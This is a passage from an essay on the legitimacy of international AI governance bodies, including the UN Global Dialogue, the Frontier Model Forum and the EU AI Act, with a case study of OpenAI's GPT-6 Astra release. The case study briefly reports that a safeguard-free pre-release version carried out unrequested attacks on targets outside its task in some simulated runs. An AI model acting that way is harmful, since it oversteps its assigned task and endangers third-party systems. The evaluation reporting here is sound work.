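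- **Integrity.** Its conduct matches its own procedures and goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food programme in Iraq failed here: more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and UN oversight bodies were accused of ignoring the organisation's own rules on accountability.
- **Openness to challenge.** Outsiders can get the information they need to judge the institution, and can contest its goals and the question of whom it answers to.

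An institution's claim is stronger the more fully it meets the conditions on injustice, benefit and integrity. People may reasonably tolerate a failing if the institution protects basic rights and every alternative is worse.

Openness matters so much because outsiders usually can't observe the rest directly. Buchanan and Keohane compare these outsiders to a used-car buyer, who can assume something is wrong if the seller won't let a mechanic look at the car. They also warn that an institution can be accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank, for example, has long answered to its biggest donors, which does little for the people its projects affect.

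The standard is meant for institutions that issue rules and penalise those who break them. Neither the UN Dialogue nor the Frontier Model Forum does this, so applying the standard to them shows how well each could justify such power if it had it.

The Dialogue does well on consent, because the General Assembly created it without a vote against, although the United States has since attacked the idea behind it. It violates nobody's rights. Its programme and summary are public, and more than 1,000 organisations could question governments in person, but outsiders can't trace what became of each submission. It is weak on comparative benefit, because its two-day discussion has not yet made any model safer, though it does give small states a hearing they would not get elsewhere.

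The Frontier Model Forum is strongest on comparative benefit, because rival companies use it to warn one another about dangers that outsiders may not know of. Its integrity is in some doubt, because its current description of its governance omits the advisory board that the founders promised. It is accountable much as the World Bank is, since its director answers to a board of paying members. The public can read its reports but not its warnings. Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing a way around a safeguard would help attackers. As a private club that advises its own members, the Forum does not need the consent of states, but it would need some public authority behind it if a law made its standards binding on everyone.

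The Dialogue therefore has a better claim to make rules, though the Forum has made more practical use of the little power it has. The standard is harder to meet in frontier AI than in trade or human rights because it relies on independent outsiders, who are few in this field and often need a developer's permission to examine its systems.

The consequences of leaving a forum also affect what it can achieve. *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (Jackson, 2025) reports that 61 nations backed the 2025 Paris statement. Britain and the United States did not, but they still had a place in New Delhi a year later.

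| | AI summits, 2023–2026 | UN Global Dialogue | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Host government, after consultation | General Assembly resolution and two co-chairs | Member companies |
| Negotiating rules | States write declarations; companies accept separate commitments | None; co-chairs write a summary | Members develop best practice |
| Carrying them out | Each state and company for itself | No rules to carry out | Each member for itself |
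| Monitoring | No official body; outside groups such as METR | None | None |
| Enforcing | None, unless a state passes a law | None | None |
| Cost of exit | Some reputation | A lost hearing | Lost warnings from other members |
| Input legitimacy | Wide attendance since Paris, but the host chooses whom to invite | Highest; open to every UN member | Lowest; frontier developers only |
| Process legitimacy | Varies by host; little follow-up on promises | Moderate; public summary, unclear use of submissions | Low; members oversee themselves |
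| Output legitimacy | Moderate; most Seoul signatories published safety frameworks | Low so far | Moderate, but hard for outsiders to verify |

### Who would have decided about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the critical level for cyber risk, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version of that framework reserves the level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the announcement. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities, and the version for other customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

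OpenAI had set the threshold, judged Astra against it and chosen the terms of release. The public had little independent evidence for judging those terms, though they may have been sensible, because people who defend computer systems can use such a model too. On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra went on sale, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, that version completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs.

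An industry pact would have changed little. Under the White House accord, which OpenAI signed at the end of that month, the company's internal team, its hired auditor and its board committee would learn of the danger. Other developers might get a warning through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI would still decide on the release, and nobody could enforce a different decision. A pact with common limits, as Amodei proposed, would let rivals object, but they have their own reasons to want a competitor's best model off the market.

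The Paris Call, which OpenAI signed two months after the release, would require the company to disclose Astra's capabilities and known risks, and other signatories could expect an early warning. However, a developer would call details of how a model attacks computers sensitive, so a bank in Barbados might read only a summary. OpenAI would still make the decision unless a national authority had set a standard that Astra failed. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted that no official EU representatives took part in the Paris meeting, although the EU has more legal power over these models than most of the governments that signed.

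The timing of the call to meet would be crucial for the institution that Norway and Finland want states to explore. If OpenAI's announcement on 1 September had triggered the call, governments would have had two days to meet before the release. Reuters reported that OpenAI had said on 7 August that it could not rule out the critical level. A rule that such a warning triggers the call would have given governments nearly four weeks.

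Even with enough time, the states might only have been able to advise. They could decide on the release if they gave the institution the power Belfield proposes for national regulators, the power to demand more tests or stronger safeguards before authorising a model. The United States would still have to enforce the decision against OpenAI. A developer would also have a reason to rate its model just below the threshold to avoid the meeting, so the institution would need its own testers.

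The EU already has powers to compel a developer. Its AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of finding that a model meets or will meet the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can demand documents and can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then request that the developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

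The Act uses the word "request", but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The company could challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, so the Commission is also accountable for its decision.

These powers have limits. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release, so OpenAI could have launched Astra in Europe on 3 September and dealt with any objections afterwards. It also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which gives the Commission less power over accidents like the one at Hugging Face. The Act covers only the European market, and Kenyans cannot vote for the European Parliament, which helped pass it. A hospital in Nairobi would be safer if OpenAI changed Astra everywhere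 to satisfy the Commission, but not if the company just stopped selling it in Europe.
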